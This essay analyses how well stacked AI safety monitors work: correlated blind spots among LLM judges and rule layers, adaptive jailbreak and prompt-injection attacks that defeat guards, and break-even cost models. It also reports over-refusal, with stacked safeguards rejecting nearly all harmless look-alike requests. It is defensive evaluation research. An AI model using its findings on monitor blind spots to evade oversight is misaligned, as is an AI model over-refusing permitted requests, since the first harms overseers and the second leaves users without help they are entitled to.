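Haiku caught 30 of the 59 cases that Opus missed. The rule layer caught 52 of them, although it was less accurate on its own. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between Opus and Haiku, and about −0.02 between Opus and the rules.

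Yang turns such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The idea is to ask how many independent layers, each missing a share *g*, would produce the observed joint miss rate. For Opus and Haiku, *g* is 0.105 and the joint rate is 0.052, so *n* is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. The operator pays for two judges and gets the protection of one and a third. For Opus with the rules, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and *n* comes to 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means that the layers overlapped a little less than chance would predict.

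The measure *n* is lowest when the more accurate layer misses only threats that the other also misses. The joint miss rate then equals the lower of the two miss rates, and *n* equals the natural logarithm of that rate divided by ln(*g*). This minimum is exactly 1 for two equally accurate layers and rises as their miss rates move apart. For the crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of threats, the minimum is at least 1.83 when paired with any of the judges. Its values of 1.91 to 1.97 are therefore almost no evidence of near-independence, because even complete overlap would have given at least 1.83.

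The pattern held across the other pairs. The judges sometimes returned "review", which sends the action to a person, and the figures below count these as misses. Any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together were worth only 1.65 and let 19 dangerous actions through, while the rule layer with a single judge let through 7 to 14.

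### Why a layer's own accuracy misleads

Yang tested whether adding a fourth judge or the rule layer to three existing judges would catch more threats, using each of the four possible sets of three. With escalations counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 threats that the three judges had let through, summed over the four sets, and the fourth judge caught 22. These totals count some threats more than once, since the same action can get past several sets. In the set made up of the three Claude judges, 32 dangerous actions got past all three. The rule layer caught 28 of them and GPT-5.5 caught 13, although GPT-5.5 missed fewer threats on its own (9.8%, against 13.9% for the rules).

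Improving a layer's own score may not help either. Yang's cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but left its added catches at 86. The team would have done better to put that work into rules for the few actions that still got through the whole stack. Likewise, when a supplier announces a lower miss rate for its judge, the buyer needs to know whether the newly caught threats include any that the buyer's own system misses.

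An extra layer still has to be accurate on the threats in question, and its misses have to differ from those of the other layers. The list of 50 patterns was as different in kind from the judges as the full rule layer was, but it added only 9 catches over the four sets because it matched so few threats.

### How escalations change the count

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges escalated between 2 and 17. Counting escalations as catches favoured GPT-5.5 in all five of the conclusions that reversed in Yang's study.

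| Measure | Escalations count as catches | Escalations count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with the other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Threats it added as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

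On the left, GPT-5.5 is the most accurate judge. It also seems somewhat independent of the Claude models, which come from another company, since pairs of Claude judges were worth only 1.21 to 1.32 layers. On the right, GPT-5.5 is an ordinary judge, and about half of that advantage is gone. The last row comes from the largest of the study's three collections of actions.

Most deployments fall between the two columns. GPT-5.5 let 8 threats through outright and escalated 47, so if a reviewer stops a share *r* of the escalated threats, the miss rate is (8 + 47(1 − *r*)) / 560. A reviewer who stops half of them brings the rate to 5.6%. Anthropic's testers refused only about 14% of the dangerous commands they saw, and a reviewer who stopped that share would bring it to 8.7%. Reviewers will probably look harder at cases already marked as suspicious than those testers did, but an operator should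 measure *r* before counting escalated threats as caught.

Counting escalations as catches also changes how the rules compare with extra judges. The four judges together then let through 5 dangerous actions, compared with 7 to 10 for the rules plus any single Claude judge. A team with good reviewers and a judge that escalates readily therefore needs the rules less than the earlier figures suggest.

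### Why a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

Choosing the second judge from a different company did little to reduce the overlap when Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections. Pairing it with each of the four original judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 layers with escalations counted as misses, about the same as two judges from one company. Pairing it with the rules gave the equivalent of 1.83 layers.

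Language models also tend to make the same mistakes in general question-answering. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

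This is only indirect evidence about judges. A judge deciding whether to block a dangerous action has only one way to be wrong, which is to let it through, so two judges that both err always agree. What matters for a stack is how often they err on the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, get closer with a measure that corrects for chance:

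(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between chance and full agreement, they score 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones scored higher when compared with models of similar ability from other developers. If that trend continues, replacing both judges with stronger ones would reduce each judge's misses, but the two judges would share a larger fraction of the misses that remain.

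Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). An operator who uses the same family for the main model and the judge may therefore get a judge that is too lenient on the main model's answers. But the researchers say they showed only a correlation, and they used exam questions with factual answers. The effect may not be as large when the judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

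Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap directly, though again on a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, similar to the correlations between Yang's judges. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes,

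*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* their average correlation. Nine judges at 0.39 come to 2.2 votes. However many judges the panel adds, the total can't pass 1/*φ̄*, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

The nine-model panel was hardly more accurate than its best member on this task and less accurate on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result, with a majority vote of 15 models scoring 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when only one model finds the answer, the other fourteen outvote it. In a safety stack, any layer can usually block an action by itself, so adding a judge can't increase the misses as long as the other layers keep working as before. The operator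 should therefore be wary of combining judges by majority vote, which can discard the catches that justified the extra judge. Letting any judge block keeps those catches, but it also keeps every judge's false alarms.

The judges' misses overlap partly because some threats are hard for both. Suppose that 90% of threats are easy and each judge misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each judge misses 60%. Each judge then misses 10.5% overall, as Opus and Haiku do. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both judges miss the same 3.8% of threats (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6²), more than three times the 1.1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. Eckhardt and Lee made this point about independently written programs in 1985, and Yang draws on it.

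It is unclear how much of the real overlap comes from difficulty. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many other layers missed it, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which layers did the scoring and how escalations counted. Kohli used disagreement among people to measure difficulty, and on the main task it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall from what independent voters would have achieved. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that models often find different things hard than people do. The cause matters to an operator because a different kind of judge can fix a blind spot that similar models share, but may do little for threats that are hard for any system to recognise.

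Dung and Mai argue more broadly that safety methods share weaknesses. They checked seven safety methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Training on human ratings, on AI ratings and on a weaker model's labels shared five of the seven conditions, largely because all three build on the same training process. They conclude that a less reliable method can deserve priority if it fails under different conditions. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, relies on judgements rather than measurements and leaves out monitoring at run time, so it can't establish how much two judges overlap. The rule layer is a measured example of their conclusion, since it was less accurate than most of the judges but more useful as an addition.

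### How far the measurements carry

The value of the rule layer depends heavily on the kind of action. It missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two collections that its developers had used to tune or patch it, but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud systems and similar infrastructure. On that third collection, rules plus a judge did better than two judges in only 1 of 12 comparisons. On the largest collection, they did better in all 12, by a significant margin. Both results count escalations as misses. Even if the two layers' errors are independent, a layer that misses half the threats lets through about half of what the other layer misses. A team whose agents do unusual work can't assume that a general set of rules will help as much as it did in this study.

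Yang's study found no sign of correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but 7 joint misses are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so it also did not establish that the two layers fail independently. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang set a standard that the odds of one layer missing should differ by no more than a factor of two depending on whether the other missed. None of the four pairs of rules and judge met this standard, though three had so little data that even perfectly independent layers would have failed it.

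The results were less favourable on another team's data. Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from RedCode, a public benchmark. With escalations counted as misses, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still complemented a judge better than a second judge did, but they were no longer nearly independent of the judges on this harder material.

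Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as the judge, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, only the model name recorded with each call revealed the switch. The switch affected 79% of the dangerous cloud actions and 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. Without the recorded names, readers could have mistaken a difference between the two versions for a difference between two kinds of threat. GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an earlier collection that didn't record model names, so nobody can check whether a similar switch happened there.

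Yang then repeated the collection with every model version fixed. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5. The same recorded version also behaved differently when the cases were submitted in a different way. Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions, compared with 6 in an older run. The overlap in misses hardly changed. With escalations counted as misses, two judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. A judge's measured error rates can therefore become outdated after an unannounced update or a change in prompt format, while the finding that similar judges fail together seems more likely to hold.

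All of these figures come from fixed collections of actions in which nobody was trying to get past the stack. An attacker who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, so only the judge could stop it.

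## How an attacker changes the measurement

A fixed test set measures how many known threats a system stops. For some threats, that is enough. If a coding agent sometimes deletes the wrong files by mistake, adding a judge won't make its mistakes harder to catch, so past incidents are a fair sample of future ones. But a person who wants forbidden help can notice that a request failed and try something else. The operator then needs to know how often attackers succeed when they adapt to the defences.

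Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than known attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested prompt injections against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and scored them on another, so the 81% rate does not just reflect attacks fitted to the test cases.

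*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against strong adaptive attackers and found none robust. It is harder to establish how much protection a defence loses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. But the fixed figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive figure only a subset of 40 vulnerable ones, so part of the rise may come from the choice of cases. A judge's score can also fall sharply on new prompts before any attacker adapts to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models. The one with the best overall accuracy scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones,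 possibly because its training data included the public prompts.

An attacker can also try again. CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. A judge's catch rate per attempt is therefore not enough to predict how many harmful goals an attacker will eventually reach. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) estimates that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also give the operator more chances to detect the attacker.

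For the necessity test, a fixed set biases the result in a predictable direction. Suppose testers collect attempts against the system without the judge, and a share *m₀* succeeds. After they add the judge, a share *m₁* of the same attempts still succeeds. An attacker who targets the new system can reuse all the old attempts and add others, so this attacker's success rate, *m₂*, is at least *m₁*. It follows that

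*m₀* − *m₂* ≤ *m₀* − *m₁*.

The right-hand side is the benefit that the fixed test measures, and it is the most the judge could provide against that attacker. Testers will instead underestimate the benefit if they collect attempts against the system with the judge and keep only the successful ones. Every attempt in that set gets past the judge, so the judge appears to provide no benefit.

The measurement also depends on which system the attacks were written for. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people against 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. A team that tests its system with attacks written for a weaker one will probably overestimate how robust its system is.

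### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Two layers can share a weakness in more than one sense once the attacker adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities and say that an earlier version of their work confused two of them.

- **Shared goals:** whether the same harmful goals are reachable past each defence when the attacker can tailor the attempt to that defence.
- **Shared inputs:** whether two defences fail on the same prompt. The joint-miss formula describes this quantity.
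- **Assembled system:** what gets through when someone attacks the whole system at once.

Suppose a team has two judges and ten harmful goals. An attacker who works on judge A alone eventually gets all ten goals past it, and the same happens with judge B. The judges therefore have identical weaknesses when measured by shared goals. But each judge catches every prompt written for the other, so they never fail together when measured by shared inputs. The attacker then works on both at once and finds prompts that pass both judges for four of the ten goals. The deployer is exposed on those four goals. The first two results could not have predicted that number, because a different pair of judges could produce the same two results and let through none of the goals or all ten when attacked together.

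### The experiment and its control

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, an open model with weak safety training, then repeated the measurements on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. They chose a weak model as the main target because they couldn't measure whether two defences fail together if the defences hardly ever failed. The harmful goals were 100 requests from a public benchmark.

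The tests covered seven safeguards. One was a guard model with 8 billion parameters. Two were probes that read the target model's activations, one near the middle of the model and the other nearer the start. Two were filters on the wording of the request, one flagging text to which the target model assigned low probability and the other flagging unusual tokens. The sixth was a standing instruction that encouraged the target to refuse. The last was a voting scheme that ran several slightly altered copies of the request and returned an answer from the majority.

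The researchers then ran an automated attacker against each safeguard separately, telling it which one it faced. Three independent runs gave 300 attempts per safeguard. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was harmful.

The most useful part of the design is a control in which the researchers ran the same attack three times against the model with no safeguard and compared which of the 100 goals succeeded each time. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. Because there was no defence, this figure reflects only the attack, the grading and how much the goals vary in difficulty.

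Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was measurably more correlated than the control, which was two attacks on an undefended model. The highest correlation was only 0.026 above the control, and the control's own three estimates differed by 0.094. Without the control, the correlations would suggest that the safeguards had strongly overlapping blind spots. Adjusting for how often each goal succeeded against the undefended model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

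This shows that the safeguards' common failures in this experiment can't be attributed to the particular safeguards being paired, not that the safeguards fail independently. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, but that isn't good evidence of independence either, because the guard blocked nearly everything and left very few failures to correlate.

Because the grading was noisy, one author relabelled 584 of the 2,400 answers by hand. This moved the control to 0.594, and no pair without the guard exceeded it. The control needs several runs. On Llama-2, the first two runs agreed at 0.504 and no pair exceeded that, which seemed to confirm the main result. A third run lowered the average to 0.304. Eight pairs were above that, and there was too much scatter to draw any conclusion.

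### What each safeguard was worth

Without a safeguard, 74% of attempts against Vicuna succeeded. The guard model cut that to 3%, and the voting scheme lowered it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference, leaving it between 72% and 75%. For this threat, a team using Vicuna had a strong case for adding the guard model and almost none for most of the alternatives.

In one of the three runs, the researchers also tried every prompt on every safeguard, so fixed and adaptive testing can be compared directly. The table covers the three safeguards that substantially changed what the model received or answered. Each figure is the share of 100 goals that were achieved.

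| Safeguard | Prompts written for the bare model | Prompts written for that safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| Instruction encouraging refusal | 68% | 79% |
| Voting over altered copies | 54% | 60% |
| Guard model | 1% | 3% |

A fixed test would have shown a benefit of eight percentage points from the instruction, but the adaptive attacker removed all of it. The voting scheme's benefit shrank from 22 points to 16. The guard model kept nearly all of its benefit, so a fixed test would have been good enough for that one decision. Differences of a few points in a single run may be due to chance.

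The tests on shared prompts also showed that some safeguards did very little. Across 800 prompts, the improbable-text filter and the probe near the start of the model had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both passed on the undefended model's answers. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison, since otherwise two inactive safeguards look like two safeguards with the same blind spot.

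A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama-2, the probe in the middle of the model blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64%. Nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway, so the pattern of successful attacks with the probe correlated at 0.965 with the pattern without it. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded, so it was the better choice despite its lower block rate.

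### The assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked complete systems on Vicuna and sent them 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The last column below counts the harmless requests that got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked them or the model refused.

| System | Harmful goals that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
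| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The other six safeguards | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding the guard to the bare model removed most of the danger and raised refusals by 18 percentage points. Adding six more safeguards to the guard reduced successful attacks from nine to seven in 300 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance, and more than tripled refusals. None of the four pairs of weaker safeguards that the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

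Testing the layers one at a time would have underestimated how often the full system refuses harmless requests. Tested alone, the seven layers refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them, which predicts a 60% refusal rate for the full system. The full system refused those 60 and 23 others. The standing instruction and the voting scheme both change how the target model responds, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. On a second sample of 400 harmless requests, the same method predicted 90%, and the full system refused 99.5%. Both samples contain requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

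Attacks also succeeded more often than predicted from single layers. Only 47% of goals succeeded against every one of the six weaker safeguards when each was tested separately, but 57% succeeded against the six together. For the four pairs, the gap was 7 to 9 points. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between layers, but judging by their own control, much of the gap on the pairs is probably due to randomness in the attack. Two runs against the bare model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of goals. The same method would therefore give a prediction seven points too low even with no layers to interact. Randomness in the attack can't explain the extra refusals, since the harmless requests involved no search and the result was identical in all three runs.

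*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluates safeguards by how much effort an attacker needs to evade them, which is closer to a deployer's problem than a catch rate is. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, it proposes testing components separately and combining the results. Separate results are an unsafe basis for a claim about the whole system, so a team that does this should check at least some of its combined estimates by attacking the assembled system.

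### A second attacker

The guard model's strong result did not hold against a different attacker, a language model that revised its requests after reading the target's replies. This attacker tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the original attacker, and was much less successful against every safeguard except the guard model.

| Attacker | Success with no safeguard | Success with the guard model |
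|---|---|---|
| Original automated search | 74% | 3% |
| Language model revising its requests | 22% | 19% |

The rise from 3% to 19% is far too large to be plausibly due to chance. More attempts can't explain it either, because the more successful attacker made about a thirtieth as many. The guard flagged the original attacker's prompts as jailbreak attempts but classified many of the new attacker's prompts as harmless.

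The three-percentage-point difference in the second row understates the guard's effect, because the attacker facing the guard had more total search. In this study, a run against a safeguard starts with the prompts from the run against the bare model and then continues searching. The same total effort without the guard would have achieved more than 22%. Trying the prompts written for the guard on the same model with the guard removed would give a cleaner estimate.

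Alotaibi and Ahmed defend the guard by noting that about 81% of the new attacker's attempts still failed against it. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so that 81% can't be credited to the guard. The evidence supports a large benefit against the first attacker and an uncertain, possibly small, benefit against the new one. The weaker safeguards might also be more useful alongside the guard against the new attacker, but the table for the assembled systems covers only the first.

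### Why the result belongs to a combination

A judge's value depends on the system around it, the model it protects and the attacker it faces. The improbable-text filter blocked all 100 prompts from one type of attack but none of the 100 that the automated search produced. The voting scheme lowered attack success on Vicuna, but the researchers found no benefit on Llama-2 when they tried identical prompts with and without it. In Anthropic's adaptive tests on 2026 models, the gains from added safeguards also varied, from very large to none, depending on the model and setting.

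The results on Llama-2, the stronger target, also show that a system can block every attack and still be useless. With all seven safeguards in place, none of 300 attack attempts succeeded, but the system also refused all 100 harmless look-alikes and all 400 requests in the larger sample. Llama-2 alone had already refused half of the look-alikes, and only about 15% of attacks on it had succeeded, so any judge could add little.

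These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the attacks were single requests to a chatbot, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over to a current commercial model, a long conversation or an agent with tools. The study also does little to test the earlier finding that a rule layer complements a judge better than a second judge does because, as Yang points out, only one of the seven safeguards was a language-model judge and none was a set of handwritten rules.

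The study's method also becomes less informative as defences improve, because there are fewer failures to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as an unsolved problem. They describe the zero on Llama-2 as no successful attack found within their search budget. This is more accurate than calling it a miss rate of zero, because a different attacker, or the same one with more time, might have found one. AISI expects people to find new ways around safeguards after release, so under its approach developers keep estimating the risk during deployment, for example by paying outsiders who report a working jailbreak.

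## False alarms, rare threats and the break-even point

Most requests to a deployed system are harmless, so even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of threats that the judge catches and *f* its false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are real:

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose one request in 100,000 is a threat, and the judge catches 95% of threats and flags 0.05% of harmless requests. Ten million requests then contain 100 threats, and the judge catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so only 95 of its roughly 5,095 flags, or about 2%, are threats.

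Benchmarks hide this problem because threats make up a much larger share of their cases than of ordinary traffic. If half the cases were threats, more than 99.9% of the same judge's flags would be correct. A supplier's precision figure (the share of flags that are correct) therefore applies only to traffic with the same mix of cases as the supplier's test.

The problem is old in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a detector once half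 its alarms were false, in a passage that Beznosov (2012) reprints for students in *Intrusion Detection*.

Catching more threats barely raises the share of flags that are real. In the first example, a judge that caught every threat would raise that share from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about *bd*, or one harmless request in 105,000.

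Whether a 2% share matters depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the 5,095 flags take about 425 hours, or four and a half hours for every real threat. If a weaker model answers the flagged requests instead, nobody has to review them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for network alarms, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring them makes the detector useless. It analyses policies that make the operator wait before responding.

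Waiting helps if more evidence arrives. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that a request is a threat by *d*/*f*, which is 1,900, and raises them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 53. A second, equally strong and independent piece of evidence would raise them to 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. But repeated flags are seldom independent. For example, a virologist whose ordinary questions trigger the judge once will probably trigger it again.

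### When a judge pays for itself

A low share of real flags doesn't settle whether the judge is worth having, because one prevented threat may be worth thousands of false alarms. The judge pays for itself when

*b* × *m* × *c* × *L* > *f* × *A* + *k*.

On the left, *m* is the share of threats that the other layers miss, *c* is the share of those that the judge stops, and *L* is the loss from one threat that gets through. On the right, *f* now counts only harmless requests that the other layers would have let pass, *A* is the cost of one false alarm, and *k* is the cost of judging one request, delay included. Strictly, *f* should be multiplied by 1 − *b*, but for rare threats that is almost exactly 1. Dividing by *bmc* gives the break-even loss per threat:

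*L* = (*fA* + *k*) / (*bmc*).

In an example with invented values, a service receives a million requests. The base rate is 0.00001, so ten are threats. The other layers miss 10% of them, or one threat, and the judge stops half of the threats they miss, so it prevents half a threat on average. It also flags 0.05% of the harmless requests that would otherwise have passed, which is about 500 false alarms at $2 each, or $1,000. Running the judge costs $0.0005 per request, or $500 in all. The operator spends $1,500 to prevent half a threat, so the judge breaks even if a threat that gets through costs $3,000.

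A team that credited the judge with 95% of all threats would calculate a break-even loss of about $158. If each threat cost $500, that team would buy the judge and lose money, because the judge would cost $1,500 per million requests and prevent only $250 in losses.

The product *mc* is the share of all threats that the judge adds to coverage. The team has to measure it on the threats that its current layers miss. A case that the judge escalates and a reviewer then approves doesn't count towards *c*, because the loss still happens. The team should measure added false alarms on the assembled system, since layers in combination can cause refusals that no single layer causes. The cost of judging should include a share of fixed costs such as testing and maintenance, which can make up most of the total on a service with little traffic.

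The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Better for the judge | Break-even loss | Worse for the judge | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $300 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| Share missed by other layers | 10% | 100% | $300 | 1% | $30,000 |
| Share of those the judge stops | 50% | 100% | $1,500 | 5% | $30,000 |
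| Added false-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.005% | $1,200 | 0.5% | $21,000 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $2 | $0.20 | $1,200 | $20 | $21,000 |
| Cost of judging a request | $0.0005 | $0.00005 | $2,100 | $0.005 | $12,000 |

The first three inputs multiply one another, so a tenfold fall in any of them raises the break-even loss tenfold. If the main model's refusals improve and the other layers miss 1% of threats instead of 10%, a judge that was worth buying last year may no longer be. The two costs add, so reducing only one of them has a limited effect. The break-even loss would still be $2,000 if the judge were free, and $1,000 if it raised no false alarms.

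The same reasoning applies to the judge's threshold. Suppose that lowering it raises the share of remaining threats that the judge stops from 50% to 60% but doubles the added false alarms to 0.1%. Running the judge costs the same at either threshold. Per million requests, the extra false alarms cost $1,000 and the judge stops an average of 0.1 more threats, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if a threat costs more than $10,000. For an operator that loses $5,000 per threat, this judge is worth buying, but lowering its threshold is not worthwhile.

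### What users lose

The harm from a false alarm is the hardest of the everyday inputs to estimate, because it affects users and the operator may never hear about it. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) divides the effects of a guardrail into three quantities. Residual risk is the probability that the guardrail accepts a harmful answer. Utility impact is the average drop in the quality of answers. Usability loss covers the harmless answers that the guardrail rejects and the delay it adds.

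They hypothesize that reducing residual risk always worsens at least one of the other two. That is roughly true of moving a threshold, but not of switching to a better judge. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and they included its product in their comparison.

The separate term for quality is useful because a false alarm often does only partial damage. If a question goes to a weaker model, the answer may be nearly as good, and then *A* is a few cents. But if the judge blocks the last step of a long task, the user may lose an hour's work. An operator can set *A* separately for each kind of request and add up the results, which is better than using the average for every false alarm.

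Kumar and colleagues use a weighted F1 score as their main measure. It combines precision with the catch rate and weights each class by its share of the test data. Because the score depends on how many attacks the testers collected and doesn't account for the size of the loss, it can't show whether a guardrail passes the break-even test.

### Net benefit

Medicine has a similar problem with diagnostic tests, which find some disease and send some healthy people for treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a method that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It gives each test a net benefit:

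sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*.

Sensitivity is the catch rate, prevalence is the base rate, and 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate. The weight *w* is how bad a false positive is relative to how good a true positive is. A doctor sets *w* by choosing the lowest probability of disease that justifies treatment and converting it to odds. A doctor whose threshold is 10% is willing to treat nine healthy people for every sick one, so *w* is 1/9.

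A judge is justified in flagging a request when the expected loss prevented exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If the request is a threat with probability *p*, this means *pL* > (1 − *p*)*A*, where *L* is the loss from a threat and *A* is the cost of a false alarm. The two sides are equal when the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are *A*/*L*, so *w* is *A*/*L*. If a false alarm costs $2 and a threat costs $10,000, *w* is 0.0002, and the operator should accept up to 5,000 false alarms for each threat stopped.

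*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* derives the formula for net benefit from profit and loss, which shows how it relates to the break-even condition. Net benefit is the profit from true positives minus the losses from false positives, divided by the number of cases and by the profit from one true positive. It is therefore measured in true positives, so a net benefit of 4 per ten million requests is worth as much as stopping four threats with no false alarms. The usual formula leaves out the cost of running the test, so for a judge *k*/*L* must also be subtracted.

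The method compares a test with two policies that need no test, treating everyone and treating no one. Here, those policies are flagging every request and flagging none. An operator flags everything whenever it switches off a feature or sends a whole subject to a weaker model. The table uses the same invented values as before, counts only the threats that the other layers miss, and subtracts the cost of judging. Each figure is the net benefit per ten million requests, measured in threats stopped.

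| Loss per threat | Flag nothing | Use the judge | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | −10 | −19,990 |
| $10,000 | 0 | 3.5 | −1,990 |
| $10 million | 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

When a missed threat costs $1,000, the operator does best without the judge, and at $10,000 it does best with it. At $10 million, flagging everything is best, because the judge misses half of the ten remaining threats and each miss costs more than millions of false alarms. Above about $4 million per threat, the judge misses too many threats to be the best option, even though it costs very little compared with the losses it prevents.

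Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, stress the difference between a test's accuracy and its usefulness. The Youden index, a common measure of accuracy, is the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose judge A catches 95% of the remaining threats and flags 1% of harmless requests, while judge B catches 60% and flags 0.01%. Judge A has the better index, 0.94 against 0.60. But at $10,000 per threat, and ignoring the cost of judging, judge A has a net benefit of −10.5 per ten million requests and judge B has 5.8. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed threats and a percentage point of false alarms, but when threats are this rare, a point of false alarms covers far more requests.

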